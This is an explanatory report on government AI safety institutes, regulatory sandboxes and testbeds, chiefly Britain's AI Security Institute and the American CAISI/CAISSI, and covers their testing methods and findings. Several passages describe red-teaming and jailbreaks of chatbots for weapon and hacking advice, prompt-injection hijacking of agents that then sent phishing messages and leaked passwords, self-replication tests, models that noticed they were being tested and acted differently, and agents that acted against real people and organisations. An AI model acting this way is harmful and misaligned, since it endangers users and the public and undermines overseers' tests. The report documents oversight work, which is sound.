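# Government AI safety institutes, regulatory sandboxes and public testbeds

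## What safety institutes, testbeds and regulatory sandboxes are

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. A testbed is a physical or digital facility where firms or researchers run technical tests on their own technology. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules or fines.

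Governments use safety institutes, regulatory sandboxes and testbeds to learn how AI systems behave before people come to depend on them. Safety institutes came out of AI policy, while sandboxes come from financial regulation and testbeds serve many technologies besides AI. Software engineers also use "sandbox" for something unrelated, a computing environment cut off from other systems for running programs safely. "Isolated test environment" is a clearer name for that.

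### Models and products

A safety institute examines general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which firms and individuals use for very different tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change as stronger ones appear. Governments officially recognised this idea in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They identified particular risks from models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, traces the institutes' notion of safety to the declaration.

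Sandboxes and testbeds mostly accept products built for a stated use, such as software that screens job applicants or reads X-rays. Many of these products contain a general-purpose model, but a regulator in a sandbox and a safety institute test for different things, and a reassuring result from one does not settle the other's question. The institute's scientists study what the model could help anyone do, including a would-be attacker, while the regulator checks whether the product would comply with the law in a particular hospital or bank.

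| | AI safety institute | Testbed | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | A general-purpose model, above all a frontier model | A technology or product, for its technical performance | A product for a stated use |
| Who tests | Mainly the institute's own scientists, often with access that the developer grants | The firm or researcher, with the facility's equipment and staff | The firm, under a regulator's supervision |
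| Stage | Before release where the developer agrees, and often afterwards | Any point from development to scaling up | Usually before the product goes on the market |
| Legal effect | None by itself, except at the EU's AI Office, which has regulatory powers | None | Guidance on the law, sometimes temporary relief from rules |

Real institutions do not always fit these columns. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST reports that it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anybody can download and run it, so the testers needed no agreement with its developer. Some testbeds accept models as well as products. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST facility, the AI Technology Evaluation, that supplies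 exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

The term "sandbox" is defined even more loosely. Relief from rules is the best-known feature of sandboxes, but the Interoperable Europe Academy (2025), a training programme of the European Commission, treats it as optional. The Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023), a staff guidance document, also allows for schemes in which the authority only advises a firm on how the law applies to its product. In practice, some regulators let participants operate without a licence, some provide technical infrastructure, and some give legal guidance without any trial of the product, so the name alone does not show whether a scheme involves testing.

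*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of "AI sandbox" in Europe. In a technical sandbox, which on its own is a testbed, developers experiment and take measurements outside the formal legal framework. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises the firm and interprets the law for it. The two can be combined. A firm may bring its own test results or run tests while in the regulatory sandbox with help from independent experts, and the regulator can then base its guidance on the results. The Commission's guidance also describes a related arrangement, the living lab, in which citizens take part throughout the experiment.

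### The basic kinds of test

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour before its release, while the developer can still add protections or hold the model back. The term does not specify a test method. According to Araujo and colleagues, by May 2024 the British institute was examining whether models could help with cyber-attacks or supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm. It was also examining how far models could carry out sequences of actions on their own and whether users could get past the safeguards.

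Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Testers act as attackers and look, for example, for "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get the model to give answers its safeguards should block. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a team with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

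An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Experimenters randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group the model, set both the same task and compare the results. If 30 of 100 people complete a laboratory procedure with the model and 20 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is ten percentage points. Testing the model alone cannot produce that figure, because a novice may misapply the model's correct answers.

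Randomized trials have a long history in medicine, but their use on AI is new. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological difficulties at every stage of a study. Some remedies are emerging, such as shared libraries of standard tasks. Official US guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is an initial draft, open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

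### How the institutes began, and their changes of name

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus government work on the most advanced models. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the Bletchley Park summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute that month and placed it within NIST.

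Other governments followed. Japan opened an institute in February 2024. In May, Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, a research centre founded in 2022, as its institute. The European Commission set up its AI Office over the first half of the year. Canada and South Korea founded institutes in November. By then, governments had agreed at a summit in Seoul to link these bodies in an international network. France created its national institute in January 2025, India announced one the same month, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

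The early institutes differed greatly in funding. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million in 2024/25, when the American institute had around a dozen staff.

These bodies then began to change their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which observers took as a sign that it would set aside issues such as algorithmic bias. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in December the international network dropped "safety" from its title. In October 2026 the American body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name does not indicate much about the kind of system the center tests. As Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super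 intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's draft on uplift uses "SI" for the same reason.

Both institutes changed their names, but the American one's mission changed more. Britain's AI Security Institute still gives its purpose as helping to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and in October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the latest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. The center is also directed to focus on "demonstrable risks", assess foreign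 systems, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

### The "first wave"

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes of 2023 and 2024 as a first wave. They describe these institutes as government bodies, made up mainly of technical specialists, that deal only with the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The institutes' main activity is evaluation, which informs their research, their work on standards, and their cooperation with industry and other governments.

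The paper argues that the lack of regulatory powers has advantages. A body that can impose duties on companies needs elaborate procedures to use that power fairly, and it becomes a target of political conflict. A small group of experts can keep pace with the technology more easily. Its place in government still gives it some bargaining power, because a company that refuses to cooperate may bring about stricter rules. How much depends on how likely companies think stricter rules are. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the British institute could not compel any company to share a model and relied on the developers' goodwill.

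The EU's AI Office falls outside the first wave, though it dates from the same period and evaluates general-purpose models. Unlike the first-wave institutes, it can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*). Araujo and colleagues also set France apart because its government gave more weight to innovation. They speculated that a second wave with that emphasis might appeal to developing countries.

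The "first wave" institutes shared a design more than a practice. When the study appeared in October 2024, only Britain had published substantial evaluation work, and Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own. Critics cited in the study already thought the design was too narrow, too close to industry, or redundant given existing standards bodies. The American center now fits the category less neatly. It is still a technical government body that works through voluntary agreements, but safety is now one of several purposes, alongside competition with foreign developers.

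### From financial regulation to AI law

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. New businesses were offering digital payments and automated investment advice under rules written for older kinds of firm, while regulators were under pressure to protect consumers better after the 2008 financial crisis. The Authority let selected firms test products under its supervision and temporarily relaxed some requirements for them. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon copied the scheme, and Buscemi and colleagues report that more than 70 jurisdictions had a sandbox by the early 2020s.

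The idea reached AI law through the European Union. In November 2020 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted conclusions in favour of sandboxes. It expected them to help small firms grow and to give regulators evidence from real use. The Commission then included sandboxes in its proposal for the AI Act. The draft wording, reproduced by ForHumanity (2024), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, kept the main features of financial sandboxes: a public authority, a controlled environment, a specific plan and a time limit. The Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, but firms do not have to take part. Outside Europe, the American AI Action Plan of 2025 also provides for sandboxes under sectoral regulators.

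The purpose of regulatory sandboxes changed somewhat when they moved from finance to AI. Financial firms tested new products under established rules, and relief from a licensing requirement could decide whether a trial took place. Under the AI Act the rules themselves are new, so a firm may value an authoritative reading of its duties more than an exemption from them. The regulator can also learn how its rules work in practice. The European Commission calls this "regulatory learning" and names AI as a field where experiments can inform the law while it is still being developed.

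### Views of what a state tester should be

These institutions reflect different views of the state's job. Britain assumes that a public tester with enough expertise can get access to models by agreement, without a regulator's powers. In the US, the tester serves national security and is also industry's main contact in government. The EU gives its AI Office legal powers because it believes a tester must be able to demand information and fine developers that refuse. Japan, Singapore and other countries with smaller institutes see a role for the state in standards, coordination and research on local needs, even where it cannot test every frontier model itself. Supporters of sandboxes want the regulator to work with a firm on a particular product before it goes on sale. Those who fund testbeds want the state to supply the facilities and leave legal judgements to others. Governments can act on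 several of these ideas at once. The EU, for example, has the AI Office and publicly funded testing facilities, and it requires member states to set up sandboxes.

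## The case for testing by agreement: the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced AI models without any legal right to see them. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, so the institute tries to be useful enough that they choose to share. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that companies keep working with it because "our evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". Skilled testers attack a company's safeguards to find holes before criminals do. In return, the government sees early what the model can do, and its scientists learn from working with the people who built it.

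On this view, the institute's lack of legal power helps. An inspector who could fine developers would have to treat each weakness as possible evidence against them, and they would have reason to show as little as possible. The institute instead reports weaknesses to developers so they can fix them. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, describes the companies' response in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "They actually strengthen their system with us."

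Beaumont has an obvious interest in that explanation, and companies may also cooperate because they fear stricter rules if they refuse. While relations are good, both motives lead to the same behaviour, so the record of cooperation cannot show which matters more. A developer's trust is also not always enough to secure access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that the institute lost its early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a request from the White House.

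### Mandate, money and place in government

The institute's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. It does not license models and cannot stop their release.

The institute's scope narrowed in February 2025, when "security" replaced "safety" in its name. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

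The change was smaller in practice than the announcement suggested. The institute kept studying how chatbots affect the people who use them. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, it found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year and 4% did so daily. In February 2026 it also published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks, a subject that has little to do with national security.

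The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Its teams cover cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and how models influence people. Others work on alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and control (how to oversee a model that may not). Technical staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up far higher pay at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Technical expertise matters more to a body that works by agreement than to one with legal powers, because a developer has little to gain from inviting testers who know less than its own staff.

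In its research plans to 2029/30, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. The £66 million on the institute's website is therefore out of date. DSIT meant the later sums to maintain current operations, so any expansion would need new money, and inflation will reduce what £60 million buys. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026.

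Part of the money goes to researchers outside the institute. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for work on making society more resilient to AI. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a further £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project. The largest scheme, the Alignment Project, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, and partners' contributions brought its total funding to £27 million.

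The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. It was part of DSIT until July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's work among other departments. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, as does the government's page on the AI Security Institute. Some accounts place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new office that houses the prime minister's staff and core Cabinet Office functions. According to the fact sheet, that office contains a separate AI Taskforce. At the end of November 2026, the institute's website still named DSIT, even beneath its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

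In a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the chair of that House of Commons committee complained that the institute took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting (Byrne, 2026).

### How the institute tests a new model

An evaluation depends first on an agreement with the developer. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. A memorandum normally records intentions and creates no enforceable duty. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has also secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. Some partnerships extend beyond testing. The one with Google DeepMind, for instance, provides for shared data and joint publications, including work on monitoring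 the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The detailed terms are harder to find out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers typically give outside assessors access to non-public information under individually drafted contracts, which the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They are describing outside assessors in general, and a government body may well negotiate better terms, but the public has little means of checking.

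The developer then gives the institute access to the model, usually through an API, an interface that lets the testers' software send it requests. The model stays on the company's computers. Sometimes the institute receives a version before release, or one with different safeguards from the public version. Both are useful because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses.

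The institute's access is also limited. It often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), although an attacker who obtained the model could. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute's website mentions "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if developers share some methods in joint projects but not the training record of a particular model.

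Next the scientists choose tests, which range from cheap and quick to slow and expensive. Software can automatically mark hundreds of short questions, as well as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In longer tasks, the model must write a complete laboratory protocol, the instructions for an experiment. For a cyber range, engineers build a simulated computer network, and the model must carry out an attack on it from beginning to end. The most expensive tests, such as uplift studies, involve people.

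The testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A poor score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that the testers gave it bad instructions or too few tools. Engineers therefore build a scaffold, software around the model that lets it run programs, keep notes and divide a problem into parts. In one experiment, the institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that an unoptimised one needed. A score therefore depends on the testers' effort as well as the model's ability, and a more patient attacker might get further.

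Chance also affects the results, so the institute normally repeats each task ten times. A model that succeeds three times scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. The institute estimates the standard error of that average by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. With 64 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05, or five percentage points. A gap of two or three points between two models would be very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

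The institute wrote software called Inspect to run such tests. Inspect sends the model its instructions, lets it use tools over many turns, and can have a second model grade the answers. The institute released it as open-source software in 2024, so anyone may use or change it, and has since added ready-made tests and a tool for searching the records of what a model did. It has also added a tool for running AI agents in isolated test environments. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The institute has been tightening its own test environments since August 2026, when it disclosed that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations.

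Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for two laboratories to run the same test and compare results, which supports Beaumont's claim that the work is reproducible. But the institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests even with the same software.

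A red team also tests the safeguards. In the New York Times report that The Star republished, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it supplied a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. An attacker's best result is a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many kinds of forbidden request. The institute records how long its experts need to find one. In spring 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

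The red team then shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. According to Beaumont, joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025, including new universal jailbreaks. The developer still decides whether to release a model.

Publication is the last step, and the institute does not publish everything, but it can publish quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Ministers soon used the findings in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April in which Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI was changing the threat they faced. The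 letter repeated the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models, according to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*.

The institute shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. Secrecy protects the public by keeping instructions for attacks from spreading, and it probably makes developers more willing to take part in testing. It also spares companies embarrassment. When the institute compared the safeguards of leading systems in 2025, it did not name the system whose safeguards its experts broke in ten minutes.

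### What the institute found in frontier models

That comparison comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and gives the best result any model had reached by a given date.

| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
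| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Open-ended biology questions, on which experts with doctorates score 38% | Below the experts in 2022 | Up to 60% higher than the experts' score |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% |

The last row covers 11 of the 20 tasks in a test called RepliBench, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did worse at the later steps, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that reasoned openly about doing so, though a few detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

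Some of these results were soon out of date. In 2025 models struggled on the cyber ranges, which required many steps in sequence. By early May 2026 two models had completed one of the simulated attacks. The institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and in May 2026 it reported that the doubling had become faster.

The institute also ran uplift studies. In one, people without scientific training wrote protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with those who had only the internet. The chance of success rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 of 100 people in the internet group had succeeded, about 54 of 100 would have succeeded in the other group. Carrying out a protocol is harder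 than writing one, but the institute reports that novices with a model's help also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

The findings on safeguards offer the best support for testing by agreement, because developers can use them to fix weaknesses. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes with a publicly known method for one system, but more than seven hours and a new method for another released six months later. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That claim is too broad, because the comparison covered only two systems and only requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. Other recent systems remained vulnerable to basic attacks.

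More capable models were not reliably safer either. In data from a public competition, general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. The companies were also strengthening their safeguards on their own, so the institute's advice may not have caused the improvement.

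### Research that needs no developer's permission

Some of the institute's best-known work did not depend on trust. Because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, the institute measured in July 2026 how long such models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have before attackers can use today's strongest abilities without restrictions.

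The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

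The headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it came out. A full run on the range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models. At that price, an attacker might accept a weaker model and try more often.

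The institute treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell from the results whether a model that stalls on a range lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than measured. But the comparison only includes closed models up to February 2026. It leaves out Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances that April, and the institute does not predict how soon open models will match them.

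The institute's experiments on political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, had more than 76,000 participants. People discussed political issues with a chatbot, and the researchers compared the change in their opinions with that of a control group. Larger models changed opinions more. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open-source models of different sizes the same additional training. Training models specifically to persuade had a greater effect than size did. A small open-source model with this training could match a much larger commercial one, so agreements with a few leading developers cannot contain the risk.

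The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with supposedly verifiable facts, but it made the models' statements less accurate. The experiment shows what models can do when they are set up to persuade, and ordinary use may be different. The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election. It then ran randomised trials comparing people who looked up political issues with a chatbot with people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. The institute notes that other studies have found otherwise.

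## The case for a national-security tester and industry contact: the American center

The American center also tests AI models by agreement with their developers, but the Trump administration wants official testing to protect national security and help American companies stay ahead of foreign rivals. It wants testing to remain voluntary and to focus on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as a model's ability to break into computers or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

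One argument for this narrow purpose is that governments know things companies do not. Intelligence agencies study how foreign hackers work, and weapons scientists know which pieces of information are dangerous. Much of that knowledge is secret, so a developer cannot buy it from a private testing firm. Demonstrable risks also cause less political dispute, because testers can count the attacks a model completes, whereas people disagree about what counts as bias or misinformation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the center's new role in June 2025, made the political case more bluntly: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

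The weakness of the approach is that some serious risks, such as a model one day evading its developer's control, might be hard to demonstrate before they cause harm. The center's mission names cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons only as examples, so its staff could study other dangers. But with about $10 million a year, the center will probably spend most of its money on the risks its mission names.

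### One mandate under three names

The institute grew out of President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. Like the other first-wave institutes, it worked on the safety of advanced AI. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute remained in place.

Officials at first planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name. Days before the change, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, including its work with other countries. The final version removed "safety" and gave the international work a different purpose. The center was now to oppose burdensome foreign rules and help make the United States dominant in international AI standards.

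The mission of June 2025 also made competition part of the center's testing. Its staff were to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track how widely people use foreign models, and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. The center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models and write security guidelines. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore welcomed the change as a continuation of the "core mission", a description that fits the center's methods better than its purpose.

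The center's mission text barely changed with its third name. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", and shortened two references to its own laboratories. The list of duties is otherwise the same as in 2025. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to rewrite its communications and digital systems to comply with the executive order behind the new term.

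### Partners and agreements

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory helps the center turn test methods into voluntary industry standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls and can use evidence from the center about how far Chinese developers have progressed.

The center turns to other departments for knowledge of weapons and attackers. Its mission includes developing methods and running evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This partly makes up for its small budget, since the center can borrow expertise it could not afford to hire. *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, a page on the unofficial reference site Longterm Wiki, reports that the center had six technical teams in April 2026, including teams for cyber-attacks,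 chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents. It also reports that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan contains 17 tasks for the center.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements to give the institute access to their models. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the three signed agreements on 5 May 2026. The center now has agreements with most of the leading American developers. It has also tested models jointly with the British institute.

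The center's publications give some idea of how useful the agreements are. For a comparison in July 2026, its staff tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers cannot get. These versions had their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off.

Government purchasing may give developers another reason to cooperate. NIST lists a memorandum under which the center helps the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate models for USAi, which offers AI tools to federal staff. A company that wants federal customers has a commercial interest in doing well in those tests, even though no law requires it to take part in any others.

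### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the administration gave the most sensitive testing to a different agency. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the order to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The administration had resisted most proposals for overseeing AI, but it now wanted to see such models early.

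Much of the order deals with defence. It gave federal agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting their own systems. It also required the Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The reasoning is that capable models will find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so somebody has to decide which repairs come first.

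The order's third section, on testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber-attacks. They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. NIST's director has a say in the design of the process but is not among those the NSA must consult about a model. The order does not mention the center.

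A developer can then take part in three ways:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences.

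The order counts the 30 days back from the date a company gives a model to trusted partners, though many summaries describe them as a review before public release. If a company plans to give partners a model on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September, and the public might not get the model until November or later. The order sets no minimum period for the government's tests and no interval between the partners' access and the public's. Officials cannot use the order to stop a release, because it expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or permit.

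Anthropic had already used a similar arrangement for Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the company first gave Mythos only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Under the order, government officials help choose the defenders. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that need better access to such tools, but it sets no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

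Lawyers and policy groups disagree about how much the order changes. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it voluntary in form but sees "significant institutional architecture" in it. The firm also describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which is doubtful given the center's agreements of the previous month. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says the administration governs AI through security policy and government purchasing instead of a regulatory regime. That seems the better description. The order creates no duty for developers, but it builds the offices and tests that a later government would need to impose one.

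### The August framework and the division of work

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier. Officials then discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. They announced no agreements after the meeting, and the standards for the tests remain classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

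American testing now has two tracks. The NSA runs the classified measurement of cyber ability, and its director decides which models are covered. The center leads unclassified evaluations, which can also cover biology and chemical weapons, and publishes its assessments of foreign models. The center's mission already specified unclassified work a year before the order, so the order did not take classified work away from it. But the tracks overlap on cyber-attacks, and both agencies could test the same developer's model, the center under its own agreement and the NSA under the framework.

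Secrecy keeps attack methods from hackers, and it also helps prevent developers from training models to answer the test questions, deliberately or by accident. But it means that outsiders cannot find mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Such laboratories do not depend on AI companies for money, but they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.

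The White House still preferred voluntary arrangements in the autumn. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump met the heads of several AI companies in late September and presented a voluntary safety pact. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Force has no role in testing under Executive Order 14409, which predates it by four months, and the center's current mission does not list it among the bodies the center coordinates with.

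### What the center found in Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directs the center to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. These evaluations are its best-known work. Because the models are open-weight, staff can run them on servers the center controls, and the developer never sees the test questions.

The first evaluation appeared in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as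 agents built on the American models to be hijacked by an attacker's instructions hidden in material they read, such as an email. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing messages and gave away users' passwords.

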